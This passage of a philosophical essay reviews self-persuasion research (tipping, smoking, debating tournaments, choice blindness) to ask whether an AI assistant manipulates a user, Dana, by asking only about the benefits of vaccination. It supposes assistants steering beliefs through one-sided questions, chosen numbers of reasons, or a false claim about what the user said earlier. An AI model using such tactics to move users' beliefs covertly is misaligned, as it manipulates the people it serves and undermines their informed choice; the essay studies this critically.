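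The two theories make opposite predictions about how the sponsor of a request affects attitude change. Janis and J. B. Gilmore tested them in 1965 by asking students to argue that all undergraduates should take extra physics and mathematics. Some students believed that the sponsor was acting for the public good, and others that it was a company with something to sell. Arguing for the company should cause more discomfort, so dissonance theory predicts more change in that group. Janis and Gilmore found more change with the public-spirited sponsor, and how much they paid the students made little difference. *Role playing, issue importance, and attitude change*, a later experiment comparing the theories, also gave dissonance theory little support. Neither result refuted it. Greenwald listed five explanations for the effect and pointed out that evidence for one needn't count against the others.

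For Dana, biased scanning is the more plausible of the two, since she said nothing she disbelieved. The sponsor result suggests that people can discount a question because of who is asking it, just as they discount an argument because of who is making it. But they can only do this if they know who is asking, and Dana doesn't know that the developer wants more people vaccinated.

Here is an illustration of what biased scanning could do to her, with invented numbers. Suppose Dana has five reasons for getting vaccinated and five against, all equally strong, so that on full reflection she would be 50% confident that she should go. The assistant asks only about benefits. She recalls four reasons for and, because one objection occurs to her anyway, one against. Let each reason be worth 0.3 in log-odds. (Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and they are convenient because independent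 pieces of evidence simply add up.) Then:

log-odds = (4 × 0.3) − (1 × 0.3) = 0.9

odds = e^0.9 ≈ 2.46 to 1

confidence = 2.46 / 3.46 ≈ 71%

If the assistant had asked only what put her off, and she had recalled four reasons against and one for, the same calculation would have left her at about 29%. The choice of question therefore makes a difference of 42 percentage points, even though all the reasons are true and her own, and she weighs each one correctly. Checking her reasons one at a time would reveal nothing wrong.

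Dana could correct for this without recalling the missing reasons. She would only have to notice that a question about benefits draws out roughly four reasons in favor for every one against from anybody whose reasons are evenly matched. The four-to-one split is then no evidence about the balance of her reasons, and she should stay at 50%. She needs to allow for how the question selected the reasons, much as she might consider who answered an opinion poll. This differs from source correction, which would mean discounting a reason because of where it came from. People are not especially good at allowing for selection even with opinion polls.

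The example assumes that a one-sided question produces a one-sided memory, and some evidence supports this. In Loman's first poster experiment, 131 people looked at an anti-alcohol poster for ten seconds, then spent thirty seconds saying aloud whatever they had thought. Those who saw a poster asking why one should drink less gave, on average, about two arguments for drinking less and hardly any against. Those who saw a poster telling people to drink less averaged about a third of one argument. Nobody had instructed the participants to argue for either side, so my invented ratio of four to one seems, if anything, too low.

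The comparison may flatter the example a little, since few students will volunteer arguments for heavy drinking into a researcher's microphone.

Memory may make the imbalance worse. In an experiment in *Explanation can cause Forgetting* (Soares and Storm, 2017), people studied arguments on several issues and then tried to think of new arguments on some of them. Afterwards they were less likely to recall the arguments they had studied on those issues. Soares and Storm didn't test one-sided questions, but when the assistant asks Dana "Is there anything else?", the effort of finding another benefit could conceivably make it even harder for her to remember the bus ride.

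A questioner can also choose which kind of reason to draw out, even among reasons for the same side. In the first experiment in *Vaccinating to Protect Others*, 352 young Polish adults took part online in September 2020, before any Covid vaccine was available to them. Some read two arguments for vaccination, some wrote reasons why it would protect their own health, and others wrote reasons why it would protect other people's. Only the question about other people strengthened participants' beliefs that vaccination was worthwhile and that people who mattered to them would approve. Through those beliefs, it indirectly raised their intention to get vaccinated. A second experiment, with 375 people, found that a poster asking about others' health raised intentions more than a poster using direct persuasion. Both writing groups in the first experiment gave their own reasons, but the researchers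 had chosen which kind. Dana's father came up without such prompting, but a developer who had read this study might prompt for reasons like that deliberately.

However, one-sided tasks don't always make people's thinking more lopsided. Greenwald asked fifty students whether college education should be general or career-oriented, then arbitrarily assigned each of them a side to defend in an essay. They first judged whether ten statements, five on each side, were valid. Students who expected to defend their own view mostly accepted the statements that supported it and rejected the others, while those who expected to argue against their own view accepted about equal numbers from each side. On a scale from −10 to +10, the groups assigned their own side averaged about four points towards it, while the groups assigned the opposing side averaged 0 and 1.7. Students' opinions also shifted towards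 the assigned side, although none of them wrote the essay.

That gives some support to the defence that Dana had spent two months thinking about the bus before the assistant spoke to her. If she had, a question about benefits may have helped her judge the case for going more fairly. If she already leaned towards vaccination, the same question put her in the position of the students who defended their own view, and they judged the statements least evenly of all. Greenwald knew which students were defending their own view because he had asked for their opinions first, whereas the assistant hadn't asked Dana for hers.

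### Smokers, drinkers, diners and monkeys

The newer experiments measure behaviour more often than opinions. In a 2009 experiment by Barbara Müller and colleagues, regular smokers who wrote down arguments against smoking waited longer before lighting a cigarette than smokers who read the experimenter's arguments. Her group later found a similar delay when a television clip included a question about why smoking is bad instead of the reasons themselves.

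Loman's posters applied the method to alcohol, with less clear results. After the ten-second viewing, people who had seen a question were less irritated than people who had seen an order, and they agreed less with statements such as "the poster tried to manipulate me". The average score for persuasive intent was 3.20 out of 7 for the questions and 3.78 for the orders. Both kinds of poster had the same purpose, so this is what we would expect on the hidden-persuader reading. But "You have to drink less alcohol!" is bossy, so people may have been right to find the question less pushy.

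In the second experiment, 122 students sat in pairs in a laboratory set up as a bar and watched film clips for an hour with free drinks available. For some of them, a poster hung behind the television. The poster had no effect on whether students drank alcohol, and about 42% drank none. Among those who did drink, students with the question poster consumed an average of 19 millilitres of pure alcohol, compared with 23 for those with the order and 26 for those with no poster. This analysis excludes four people, including two in the question group who had said they planned to drink as much as they could for free. There were grounds for excluding them, but when all four are included, none of the differences is statistically significant.

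Loman and colleagues tested the posters again on 149 people who thought they were taking part in a beer tasting. Neither poster changed how much they drank. This may be partly because 44% of the people in a room with a poster hadn't noticed it, and a question can't draw out reasons from someone who hasn't read it. But this can't fully explain the result, because roughly three-quarters of those who had the poster in front of them throughout the tasting did see it, and it didn't work any better on them.

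The effect was much larger in a study of restaurant tips. In the first experiment of *Self-persuasion as marketing technique*, 106 guests at a Dutch lunchroom filled in what they took to be a customer satisfaction survey while they waited for the bill. One version ended by asking for two reasons why a waitress deserves a tip, and another supplied two reasons. Guests who wrote their own reasons tipped €1.10 on average. Those who read the supplied reasons tipped €0.37, slightly less than the €0.41 from guests whose survey didn't mention tips. Independent judges found the two sets of reasons about equally convincing.

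Some of those extra 70 cents may have come from social pressure, however, rather than from guests finding their own arguments more convincing. The guests folded the survey and handed it to the waitress with their payment. Someone who had just written that waitresses deserve tips for friendly service may have tipped a friendly waitress well to avoid embarrassment. The guests who only read reasons had written nothing of their own on the sheet.

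*Convince Yourself to Do the Right Thing* (Lemmen, Keizer and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest of these experiments, held in a Dutch primate park where visitors walk among free-roaming squirrel monkeys and mustn't lure them. On the path to the enclosure, some visitors passed three signs with arguments, for example that luring intimidates the monkeys. Others passed a sign reading "Why should you not lure the monkeys?", all four signs, or none. Observers dressed as visitors watched 2,264 people, and 350 people rated the importance of the rule from 1 to 7 in a separate questionnaire.

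| Signs on the path | Visitors who lured monkeys | Importance of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 5.63 |
| Arguments | 7% | 5.85 |
| Question | 7% | 6.05 |
| Arguments, then question | 11% | 6.02 |

The supplied arguments and the question had exactly the same effect on behaviour. Only visitors who saw the question alone rated the rule as significantly more important than those who saw no signs did, and Lemmen and colleagues conclude that people valued the rule more when they generated the arguments themselves. But the difference in ratings between the question and the arguments was small and well within what chance could produce (p = .640), so the experiment doesn't show that eliciting reasons works better than supplying them on either measure. Pooling the groups gives better evidence for the question. Visitors who saw it, with or without the arguments, rated the rule's importance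 at 6.03, and the rest rated it at 5.73.

If the question makes people care more about a rule, while supplied arguments only get them to obey it, that would count in favour of elicitation. Dana would presumably rather go to the clinic because she thinks it matters than just to obey a sign. But biased scanning would also inflate her sense of how much it matters, and the monkey question was as one-sided as the assistant's question.

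Visitors who saw both the arguments and the question lured the monkeys more than those who saw only the question. Lemmen and colleagues had considered beforehand that this might happen, because people might feel the park was checking whether they had read the signs. A nurse who explains the benefits of vaccination and then asks Dana why she should be vaccinated could run into the same problem.

### When the advantage disappears

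In *Helping made easy*, Müller, van Someren and colleagues found that students were more likely to help someone after writing two reasons for helping than after writing ten, which suggests that authorship alone does not give arguments their force. They asked students in a university cafeteria to write down either two or ten reasons why it is good to help others. Other students read two or ten reasons, which the researchers had selected as the best from an earlier round. Then a young woman at the same table, who was working with the experimenters, asked for feedback on an eight-page essay. Of the students who wrote two reasons, 90% agreed to help her, compared with 33% of those who wrote ten, which was about the same as the 37% of students who had done neither task. Reading had the opposite pattern, with 30% agreeing after two reasons and 60% after ten.

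The usual explanation is that people treat ease as evidence. If two reasons come quickly, they assume there are many more, and if the tenth comes slowly, they may suspect the case is weak. Students did find it harder to give ten reasons, but their difficulty ratings didn't statistically account for the drop in helping. If this explanation is right, the questioner can influence people through the number of reasons requested as well as the topic. A developer who wants Dana to feel that the case for vaccination is overwhelming should ask her for only two benefits. Asking for ten would bring out more of what she thinks but might put her off vaccination.

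People also have to care about the subject. In the second tipping experiment, 131 students imagined a lunch and said what they would tip. Writing their own reasons made a difference only for students who scored at least 5.9 out of 7 on how important tipping was to their self-image, and the average score was 3.5. *Role playing, issue importance, and attitude change* likewise found that improvising was more persuasive than passive exposure only on an issue of high importance. This limits the method's usefulness for selling people things they are indifferent to, but also means that it works best on the matters people would least like others to influence.

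A brief feeling of control can affect how well self-persuasion works. In *Re-Examining the Agentic Shift*, 120 students pressed keys and heard tones. For half of them, the tones mostly followed promptly and predictably, which made the students feel they were causing the tones. For the others, the tones mostly came late, at random or even before they could press. All the students then spent two minutes either writing reasons to keep the city of Nijmegen clean or reading the city's own reasons. Neither method was better overall. But among students who had just felt in control, 48% of the writers volunteered for a campus clean-up, against 10% of the readers. Among the rest, the readers volunteered somewhat more often, 33% to 20%, though that gap could be due to chance. The tones had nothing to do with litter, so the feeling of control strengthened the writers' own arguments without giving them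 any actual control over the decision. This counts against the idea that feeling autonomous is a sign of actual autonomy.

Briñol and colleagues found that people arguing for something they opposed persuaded themselves more when they aimed the arguments at themselves, whereas people arguing for something they already favoured persuaded themselves more when they aimed the arguments at somebody else. In both cases they had apparently tried harder because they expected the audience to be harder to convince. So if Dana is already mildly in favour, "What would you say to a friend who kept putting it off?" may persuade her more than the assistant's original question, and it would also sound less like an attempt to persuade her.

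### Why one's own arguments persuade

When people's own arguments do work better than supplied ones, researchers usually give the three reasons Loman lists: weaker correction, less resistance and a better fit with people's concerns.

The evidence for weak source correction comes largely from an experiment that Thomas Mussweiler and Roland Neumann published in 2000. They found that people tend to correct for the influence of outside information but not of information they generated themselves. The experiment concerned primes, which are words or ideas that affect a later judgement without being reasons for it. Persuasion researchers have applied the finding to arguments, and it may well hold for them too. But failing to correct for a prime is simply a mistake, because nobody would want one to affect her judgement. Dana's thought that her father has bad lungs is a reason, so she needs to correct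 for it only if she gives it more weight than it deserves.

An experiment can show whether people give such thoughts extra weight only if it varies who wrote an argument separately from what the argument is about. Most of the experiments above don't do this. The lunchroom guests and the smokers in Müller's laboratory wrote arguments that were both their own and about their own concerns. Having outside judges rate two sets of arguments as equally convincing doesn't solve this, because the judges don't know what a particular guest cares about.

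*Examining causal components and a mediating process underlying self-generated health arguments* (Baldwin, Rothman and colleagues, 2013) separated the effect of an argument's source from that of its content. In the first experiment, 76 students rated their own arguments for exercise more favourably than other arguments, which explained why writing them improved their attitudes. In the second, 107 daily smokers wrote or read arguments for quitting, and the researchers varied whether the content matched each smoker's own concerns about smoking. The results suggested that smokers favour their own arguments because the content matches their concerns, not because they are the source. By way of these more favourable ratings, writing their own arguments also indirectly strengthened smokers' intentions to quit and made them more likely to try within a month.

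This experiment counts against the hidden-persuader reading more directly than any other here. On that reading, Dana's reasons escape her scrutiny because they seem to have no outside source. If Baldwin and colleagues are right, the thought about her father would have moved her about as much if a nurse who knew the family had said it. The assistant would then have efficiently found a reason that persuaded her, without hiding anything that made it persuasive.

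A single experiment with 107 smokers can't establish that authorship never matters. A sample that size, once divided into groups, can easily miss a modest effect, and smokers who already know the arguments against smoking may differ from people thinking about something new. But other evidence also casts doubt on the importance of authorship. The Institute for PR summarises a 2019 study in which Catapano, Tormala and Rucker asked people to argue against their own view of a policy. Those who first imagined themselves as someone with the opposing view found their own arguments less persuasive. They had still written the arguments themselves, but the arguments appealed to the other person's values. When the imagined person disagreed about the policy but shared their values, taking that person's perspective made the arguments more persuasive. If authorship were the main reason people were persuaded,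 it should have mattered much less whose values the arguments appealed to.

Resistance probably plays a part too, mainly where people feel pushed. Smokers and drinkers have had years of lectures, and Loman's participants were plainly more annoyed by an order than by a question. But the order didn't make them drink more than having no poster did, and real defiance would be expected to have that effect. Visitors to the primate park had little reason to resent advice about monkeys from the monkeys' keepers, and supplied arguments worked as well there as the visitors' own. Less resistance could explain why elicitation does better in some places than in others, but that explanation fits either reading of Dana's conversation.

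The cafeteria experiment doesn't fit any of the three explanations well. Students who wrote ten reasons came up with all of them themselves, and nobody lectured them. Their reasons presumably fitted their concerns about as well as two would have, though the later ones may have been a stretch. Yet writing ten reasons had no effect. Whichever explanation is right, ease, effort and a sense of control seem to affect how much people's own arguments persuade them.

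Suppose fit explains most of the effect. That clears the assistant of one charge, but it gives little support to the own-reasons test. If an argument that fits a person's concerns persuades equally well whoever states it, the test relies on a distinction that makes no difference to how the influence works. A nurse who listened to Dana for ten minutes and then mentioned her father would fail a test that the assistant passes, although she would be appealing to the same concern with the same effect.

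The fit between people's arguments and their concerns also doesn't answer the complaint that questions draw out only some of their reasons. In the illustration, Dana went from 50% to 71% without giving any reason extra weight for being her own. Her reasons against vaccination, the wasted day and the forty minutes on the bus, fit her concerns just as her worry about her father's lungs does. Baldwin and colleagues studied whether smokers overrate the arguments they produce, but not what happens to arguments that a question never brings up.

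The experiments that compared people's own reasons with supplied ones asked for reasons on one side only. None included a group that had to give reasons for and against with equal care. If such a group changed nearly as much as people who gave only one side, the good fit of their own reasons would be enough to explain the change. If the change mostly vanished among people whose reasons were evenly balanced, much of what researchers call self-persuasion would be an effect of which side the question asked about. For smoking, the two groups might differ only slightly, because most smokers would find the case for quitting stronger even after considering both sides. For a decision as finely balanced as the one in the illustration, the direction of the question could account for nearly all of the change.

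## People assigned a side to argue

Debating tournaments assign speakers a side at random, but the speakers think up the arguments themselves. If speakers on opposite sides come away with different beliefs, the difference shows how much being assigned a side influences people, even when they supply all the reasons. Researchers found shifts like this in laboratory role-playing experiments in the 1950s. One might expect tournament debaters to be less affected, because they regularly argue for whichever side they are given.

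In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) tested this at four international debating competitions. Those in Munich and Rotterdam took place in person, while those in Amsterdam and London moved online because of the pandemic. The 473 debaters came from 58 countries and had on average more than two years' experience. In each round they learned the motion and their side, had 15 minutes to prepare without looking anything up, then debated for about an hour. The 19 motions covered subjects such as geoengineering, the regulation of technology companies and freedom of movement in the EU.

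Debaters filled in surveys before the first round, after each preparation period and after each debate. Some questions concerned facts that would help one side. For example, for the motion regretting free movement, debaters estimated the probability that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area, Europe's passport-free zone, did the UK more harm than good. They also estimated the probability that the proposing side would win at least half of the parallel debates, excluding their own so that a high opinion of their own speaking couldn't affect the answer. Finally, they divided up to ten euros between a neutral charity and one whose cause suited one side of the motion.

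Accurate estimates could win a cash prize. The chance of winning it was:

1 − (outcome − stated probability)²

Here the outcome is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A debater who thinks a statement is 60% likely to be true has a 76% chance of the prize if she reports 60% and a 75% chance if she reports 70%, so exaggerating slightly lowers her chance of winning.

Before the tournaments, the two sides held the same factual beliefs on average. The table shows how far apart they were afterwards. Positive numbers mean that debaters leaned towards the side they had drawn.

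| Measure | Gap after preparing | Gap after debating |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in helpful facts | 7.2 percentage points | 5.1 percentage points |
| Confidence in the side's case | 5.9 percentage points | 7.9 percentage points |
| Donations, on a nine-step scale | 0.10 of a step | 0.20 of a step |

All these gaps are statistically significant except the donation gap before the debate. The working paper *Self-Persuasion* (2019), which covered only the two in-person tournaments, reported a shift in donations before the debate. That shift disappeared online, where the donation question came last and debaters were short of time. The gaps in belief and confidence after preparation are about a quarter of a standard deviation. Averaged over the three measures, the effect was about a fifth as large as in the laboratory studies that Schwardmann and colleagues reviewed.

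The debate didn't undo the shift. Confidence seems to have grown more polarised, but only the online tournaments measured it after the debate, and the gap there was already 6.9 points beforehand. None of the changes between the two surveys was statistically significant, although the study could easily have missed a modest narrowing. The debaters had listened to each other, since at the online tournaments the number of arguments they could think of for the other side rose from 2.8 to 3.5. Factual disagreement between left-leaning and right-leaning debaters also shrank during the debates, from 4.6 points to 1.4. Many of them were arguing against their own politics, so the debate didn't reinforce the political division as it did the division between assigned sides.

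The debaters may have answered the surveys to support their own side rather than to report what they believed. Schwardmann and colleagues raised the prize for some questions at the online tournaments from 5 euros to 50, and the gap in factual beliefs didn't shrink. This is weak evidence of sincerity, because under the scoring rule a debater who shaded her honest answer by four percentage points would give up only about 8 cents of a 50-euro prize. The gap's persistence is better evidence. Debaters answered factual questions about all the motions again at the end of the online tournaments, when most of them had since argued about something else, and the gap was still about four-fifths as large as it had been straight after the debates.

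The gap in factual beliefs was about 4 points among debaters with more than the median years of debating experience, compared with 10 among the rest. But the experienced debaters were no better at judging the strength of their side's case.

### Defending one's own view against a chatbot

The debaters argued one side and heard the other from their opponents. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, varied which side people had to argue. They recruited 527 Americans, of whom 469 argued in writing with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, on issues including voting by mail and drilling for oil and gas. The chatbot played an outspoken acquaintance at a party, and participants had to take the opposite position. Some defended their own view against the chatbot, while others had to argue against their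 own view as the chatbot championed it.

Both groups therefore saw arguments on both sides. Participants who defended their own view got the case against it from the chatbot, while those who argued against their own view had to make that case themselves. If people give extra weight to arguments they come up with themselves, the second group should have moved further towards the opposing view.

Participants who defended their own view shifted more towards the other side's opinion than those who did not (effect size d = 0.20, p = 0.021). If one picked a person at random from each group, the one who had defended her own view would have moved further about 56% of the time. Feelings towards people on the other side also softened more in that group (d = 0.21, p = 0.008), although Zhu and colleagues had predicted the reverse.

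This is some evidence that writing the arguments yourself doesn't make them much more persuasive, but the comparison has several weaknesses. The chatbot probably argued better than people doing a paid online task, so the quality of its arguments may explain the result. It also argued well for what the other group already believed, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that this discouraged that group from reconsidering. About 17% of the people assigned to argue against their own view didn't do so, which would tend to hide any effect of the exercise. The shift in opinion was also an exploratory measure, and the p-values aren't corrected for multiple comparisons.

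The other 58 participants wrote essays alone, either for their own view or against it. People who defended their view to the chatbot moved further towards the other side than people who defended it in an essay (d = 0.43, p = 0.017), as expected, since nobody argued back at the essay writers. Among people who argued against their own view, the chatbot made no significant difference to how far they moved, but with so few essay writers, the study could have missed a fairly large difference. It also couldn't separate the effect of an AI partner from the effect of having any conversation.

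Results from a follow-up two weeks later were more favorable to self-persuasion. Returning participants who had argued against their own view with the chatbot now scored slightly higher on a questionnaire about seeing things from other people's perspectives, though they hadn't improved during the first session. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people may forget a chatbot's arguments sooner than the ones they struggled to produce themselves. This analysis was also exploratory, and the comparison group was ten returning essay writers.

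The researchers told participants that the study was collecting data for AI training, and revealed only in a debriefing message that they had been trying to change participants' attitudes. Researchers often hide an experiment's aim because people who know it may adjust their answers to suit it, and an ethics board had approved the plan. The concealment makes the study a useful case for the own-reasons test. Under the boldest version of the test, the researchers did not manipulate anyone who changed her mind through arguments she wrote against her own view. The test doesn't rule out manipulation where the chatbot did the persuading, even though those participants could see an opponent making a case and could answer it. But if either group had a complaint, it would be about the hidden aim, which the researchers kept from both.

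### Why a random side is no evidence

Suppose that a debater called Ines draws the side that regrets free movement. For any claim T about the world:

odds of T given her side = prior odds of T × P(her side | T) / P(her side | not T)

The draw gives her that side half the time whether T is true or false, so the ratio is 1 and learning her side should leave her odds unchanged. The results of the 2018 survey of British opinion were already fixed, and a draw at a debating tournament has no connection with them. If her belief about the survey changes with the draw, the change isn't a response to new evidence about the survey.

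A defender of self-persuasion can reply that Ines never based her conclusion on the draw. She spent 15 minutes thinking about how free movement might have harmed people in Britain. If she thought of some real harms, they give her a reason to expect that many British people had noticed them.

Kelly's *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* describes a case that supports this reply. Cebes is sure that human beings don't have immortal souls, so when Socrates argues that they do, Cebes examines the argument more closely than he otherwise would and finds a real equivocation in it. His conviction explains how he found the flaw, but he rejects the argument because of the flaw, which would be just as good a reason if someone who believed in immortal souls had found it. Similarly, the draw may explain why Ines thought of a particular cost without being part of her case.

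The reply succeeds for each individual reason but not for the balance of reasons. If Ines had drawn the other side, she would have looked for benefits, as the debaters across the room had just spent 15 minutes doing. Kelly himself thinks that people who know which way their evidence is likely to lean should become less confident in whatever it leans towards.

Salow, in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, argues for the stronger claim that people can't deliberately slant their own inquiries if they take full account of what they are doing. He compares them to a juror who has heard only the prosecution. She knew that the prosecutor would bring up incriminating facts, so if they are about as damning as she expected, she should keep an open mind. Ines likewise knew that she would find something to say against free movement. She should change her mind only if her arguments turn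 out better or worse than she expected, and over hundreds of debaters and 19 motions these surprises should roughly cancel out. A gap of 7 points between the averages therefore suggests that many debaters made a mistake.

Salow leaves open whether his argument extends to armchair inquiry, which produces no new facts. The debaters could do only this kind of inquiry in their 15 minutes, so the gap doesn't quite prove that they were irrational. Still, it's hard to see why armchair thinking should be exempt, since they knew which way they had been thinking.

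Schwardmann and colleagues also estimated how much of the shift came from this lopsided search. After preparing, debaters had on average almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. This imbalance accounted for 44% of the gap in confidence but only 14% of the gap in factual beliefs. Counting arguments doesn't capture how strong they seemed, so these figures may be too low. If they are roughly right, though, discovering real reasons can't explain most of the gap in factual beliefs.

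Dana's search may well have been more lopsided than the debaters', since Dana had no opponent to prepare for. At the online tournaments, only 57% of the arguments debaters had in mind before speaking favoured their own side, presumably because they had to prepare for replies.

### The debater knows about the draw

Ines can correct for the slant because the draw that assigned her side is public and she knows what she spent her preparation time looking for. Dana, by contrast, doesn't know why the assistant asked its question.

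In an example of Kelly's, your only source of information about a man called Leopold passes on everything bad about him and withholds everything good. Your low opinion of Leopold is reasonable until you find this out, and becomes unreasonable if you then don't adjust it. By this standard, the fault is Ines's alone if her beliefs follow the draw, while Dana may be reasonable in her confidence that she should go, even if it is higher than her reasons as a whole support. The comparison isn't exact, since Dana's own memory selected the reasons, and Kelly finds it harder to judge cases in which the bias lies in the person's own thinking. But someone else's question prompted her to search her memory for reasons on one side.

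If an assistant asks what good a vaccination might do, Dana might also take the question as a hint that it has grounds for thinking the vaccination would do some good. How much weight she should give this hint depends on whether the assistant would have asked the same thing if the vaccination were a bad idea. A conscientious developer wouldn't promote a useless vaccine, so the question is some evidence that vaccination benefits people in general. But it isn't evidence about Dana in particular, because the assistant would have asked the same question of someone who lived three hours from the clinic. If a gym's assistant asks every visitor what good a membership might do them, its question is as uninformative as the draw.

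The debaters suggest that telling Dana what the developer is up to would not be enough, because they knew their sides were random and shifted anyway. The tournaments' judges, most of them presumably former debaters, predicted a confidence gap of 7.7 points at the online tournaments, close to the actual gap of 7.2. Many advocates assume that they can argue a case without being persuaded by it, according to Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020) in *The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices*, and lawyers have a professional interest in believing this. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, found that law students who drew a side at random for a classroom argument were overestimating its chances within 40 minutes. Reminding them that predicting calls for more neutrality than advocating made no difference.

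These results weaken one way to defend the assistant, which was to have it announce its aim and see whether Dana's answers still moved her. Ines knew more about the source of her slant than the announcement would tell Dana. If people in Ines's position still shift their views, an influence may survive disclosure only because people are bad at correcting for it. Disclosure would still let Dana ask herself what she had left out, or end the conversation.

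Even so, nobody manipulated Ines. The organisers wanted a good debate and didn't care what she believed afterwards. Now suppose that one of them campaigns against free movement and secretly fixes the draw so that undecided debaters always argue his side. Ines prepares the same speech, and her beliefs shift just as much as before. He has manipulated her according to any theory on which manipulation depends on hidden influence or hidden aims. Yet she would give the same reasons after the fixed draw as after the fair one, so by the boldest version of the own-reasons test he has not manipulated her. Dana's developer also chose her side on purpose, but he never led her to believe it was chosen at random.

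## People who judged their own arguments as a stranger's

The debaters knew that a draw had decided which arguments they looked for, yet their beliefs still moved towards the side they drew. Perhaps they examined their own arguments less closely than they would have examined an opponent's. If people generally do this, the own-reasons test is much less attractive, because Dana's reasons count as the work of her judgement only if she has checked them as well as thought of them.

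Her first reason was that the vaccination might save her from losing another week of work, as she did last winter. A flu vaccine could have prevented that only if she had flu, and plenty of other winter viruses can keep someone in bed. If a leaflet had told her that flu had kept her off work for a week last year, she might have asked how anyone knew, but nobody asked when she said it herself.

### The same argument under a stranger's name

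In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested whether people are more critical of an argument when they think someone else wrote it. They gave 237 Americans five short logic problems online. In a problem of this kind, participants might be told that a shop sells apples and that none of its apples are organic, then asked what follows about the shop's fruit. The correct answer is that some of the fruit isn't organic, and a tempting wrong answer is that none of it is. Participants chose one of five answers to each problem and wrote down their reasons.

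They then saw all the problems again. For each one, the researchers reminded them of their own answer, showed them a different answer with an explanation, supposedly from another participant, and let them change their minds. For one problem, the researchers had switched the labels. The "other participant's" answer and explanation were the ones the person had written a few minutes earlier, and the answer shown as her own was one she had never given. This false answer was the right one if her real answer was wrong, and a common wrong one if her real answer was right.

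At the end, the researchers described the trick and asked participants whether they had noticed it. In the first experiment 53% said they had, although only about a third of those could identify which problem it was. Trouche and colleagues excluded everyone who said yes. The remaining participants had almost certainly taken their own argument for a stranger's, and more than half of them rejected it. A second experiment with 174 people had very similar results.

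| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had noticed the swap | 53% | 46% |
| Of the others, rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when it supported a wrong answer | 66% | 69% |
| Rejected it when it supported the right answer | 41% | 43% |

These people rejected their bad arguments more often than their good ones, so they weren't just being contrary. They hadn't made this distinction while writing the arguments. In the second experiment, participants gave a quick, intuitive answer to each problem, then had to write an argument for it and could change their answer. Most kept their answers, and they were about as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one. Among those who later missed the swap, 53% had answered the swapped problem correctly before they wrote their arguments and 43% afterwards. After they had judged the same arguments as a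 stranger's, 64% had the correct answer.

But the researchers changed more than the name on the argument. By attributing a different answer to participants, they also made the argument contradict a conclusion that participants thought they held. Trouche and colleagues believe that people are less critical of any argument whose conclusion they accept, whoever wrote it. This would fit the experiment in which smokers seemed to favour their own arguments for the content rather than the source. It would also mean that a nurse's argument for vaccination gets less scrutiny from Dana if the two already agree.

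People who had been wrong saw the right answer under their own name, and some may have kept it because they could see it was right, without finding any flaw in the argument they rejected. To isolate the effect of authorship, an experiment would have to show people their own argument as a stranger's without changing their answer. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the original design, so the figures rest on two experiments by one team.

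### Defending answers they never gave

The swap comes from research on choice blindness, the failure to notice when you are given something other than what you chose. In the original experiment, published in 2005, people picked the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. People objected to only 13% of the swaps. When they didn't object, they usually explained what they liked about the face they had turned down.

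*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to politics. At Lund University in Sweden, 140 people marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 proposals, such as returning schools to state control. The tablet moved two of each person's answers to the opposite side of the scale, and an experimenter then went over those two and two others with them. All the participants read the answers aloud and could change them with a click. Half also had to explain why they held each view, while the experimenter avoided joining in. Participants corrected 48% of the altered answers and accepted the rest as their own. In a repeat with 232 people, they corrected 50%.

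A few minutes later, participants rated the same proposals on paper. When they had accepted an altered answer, their opinions moved towards it by about 20 points out of 100 if they had only read it aloud, and by about 30 if they had also explained it. A week later, the shifts were about 10 and 20 points, and for more than four in ten of the accepted answers, people were still on the opposite side of the scale from where they had started.

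Explaining therefore seems to have made the shift larger and helped it last, but this comparison leaves out the altered answers that people corrected. People who had to explain corrected somewhat more of them (53% against 44% in the first experiment, and 56% against 46% in the second). That difference may be chance. If it isn't, giving reasons helped some people realise that the answer wasn't theirs, and the explainers who still missed the change may have been the ones with the weakest opinions. When Strandberg and colleagues counted all the altered answers, explaining added only about 3 points to the average shift, which wasn't statistically significant in either experiment. So asking for reasons may have protected some people while moving others further from their original view.

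These experiments are a problem for the strongest version of the own-reasons test. The experimenter gave participants no argument and only asked them why they agreed with a statement. If explaining did add to the shift, that part of it came from reasons people stated themselves, so it counts as non-manipulative under the test. But they were defending a view that a rigged tablet had assigned to them. People who gave no reasons shifted too, so the deception caused most of the shift. This doesn't explain why the rest was non-manipulative.

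An AI assistant could mislead Dana in a similar way without a tablet. It might say, "Last month you told me you'd decided to get vaccinated. What made up your mind?" If she had never said that, she might correct the assistant, or she might start giving reasons. An assistant with an unreliable memory could do this by accident.

Researchers disagree about how often people are really blind to a swap. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reports two experiments in which 64 people chose between pictures on a computer. With colour photographs, participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time, but afterwards they could identify 83% of those they hadn't reported. Most of the participants who never reported a swap said they had thought the wrong picture was part of the experiment, so they had gone along with it and given reasons for choosing it. With black-and-white faces, which are harder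 to remember, participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they hadn't reported. Social pressure also affects reporting. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* that people report more swaps when the experimenter seems unreliable.

This criticism applies less to Trouche and colleagues, who asked everyone about the trick afterwards and excluded anyone who claimed to have noticed it. The Lund experiments counted only the corrections people made at the time, so some participants may have known that an answer was wrong and politely defended it anyway. They would then have been doing counter-attitudinal advocacy, which also changes people's minds, but they wouldn't have been mistaken about their own views.

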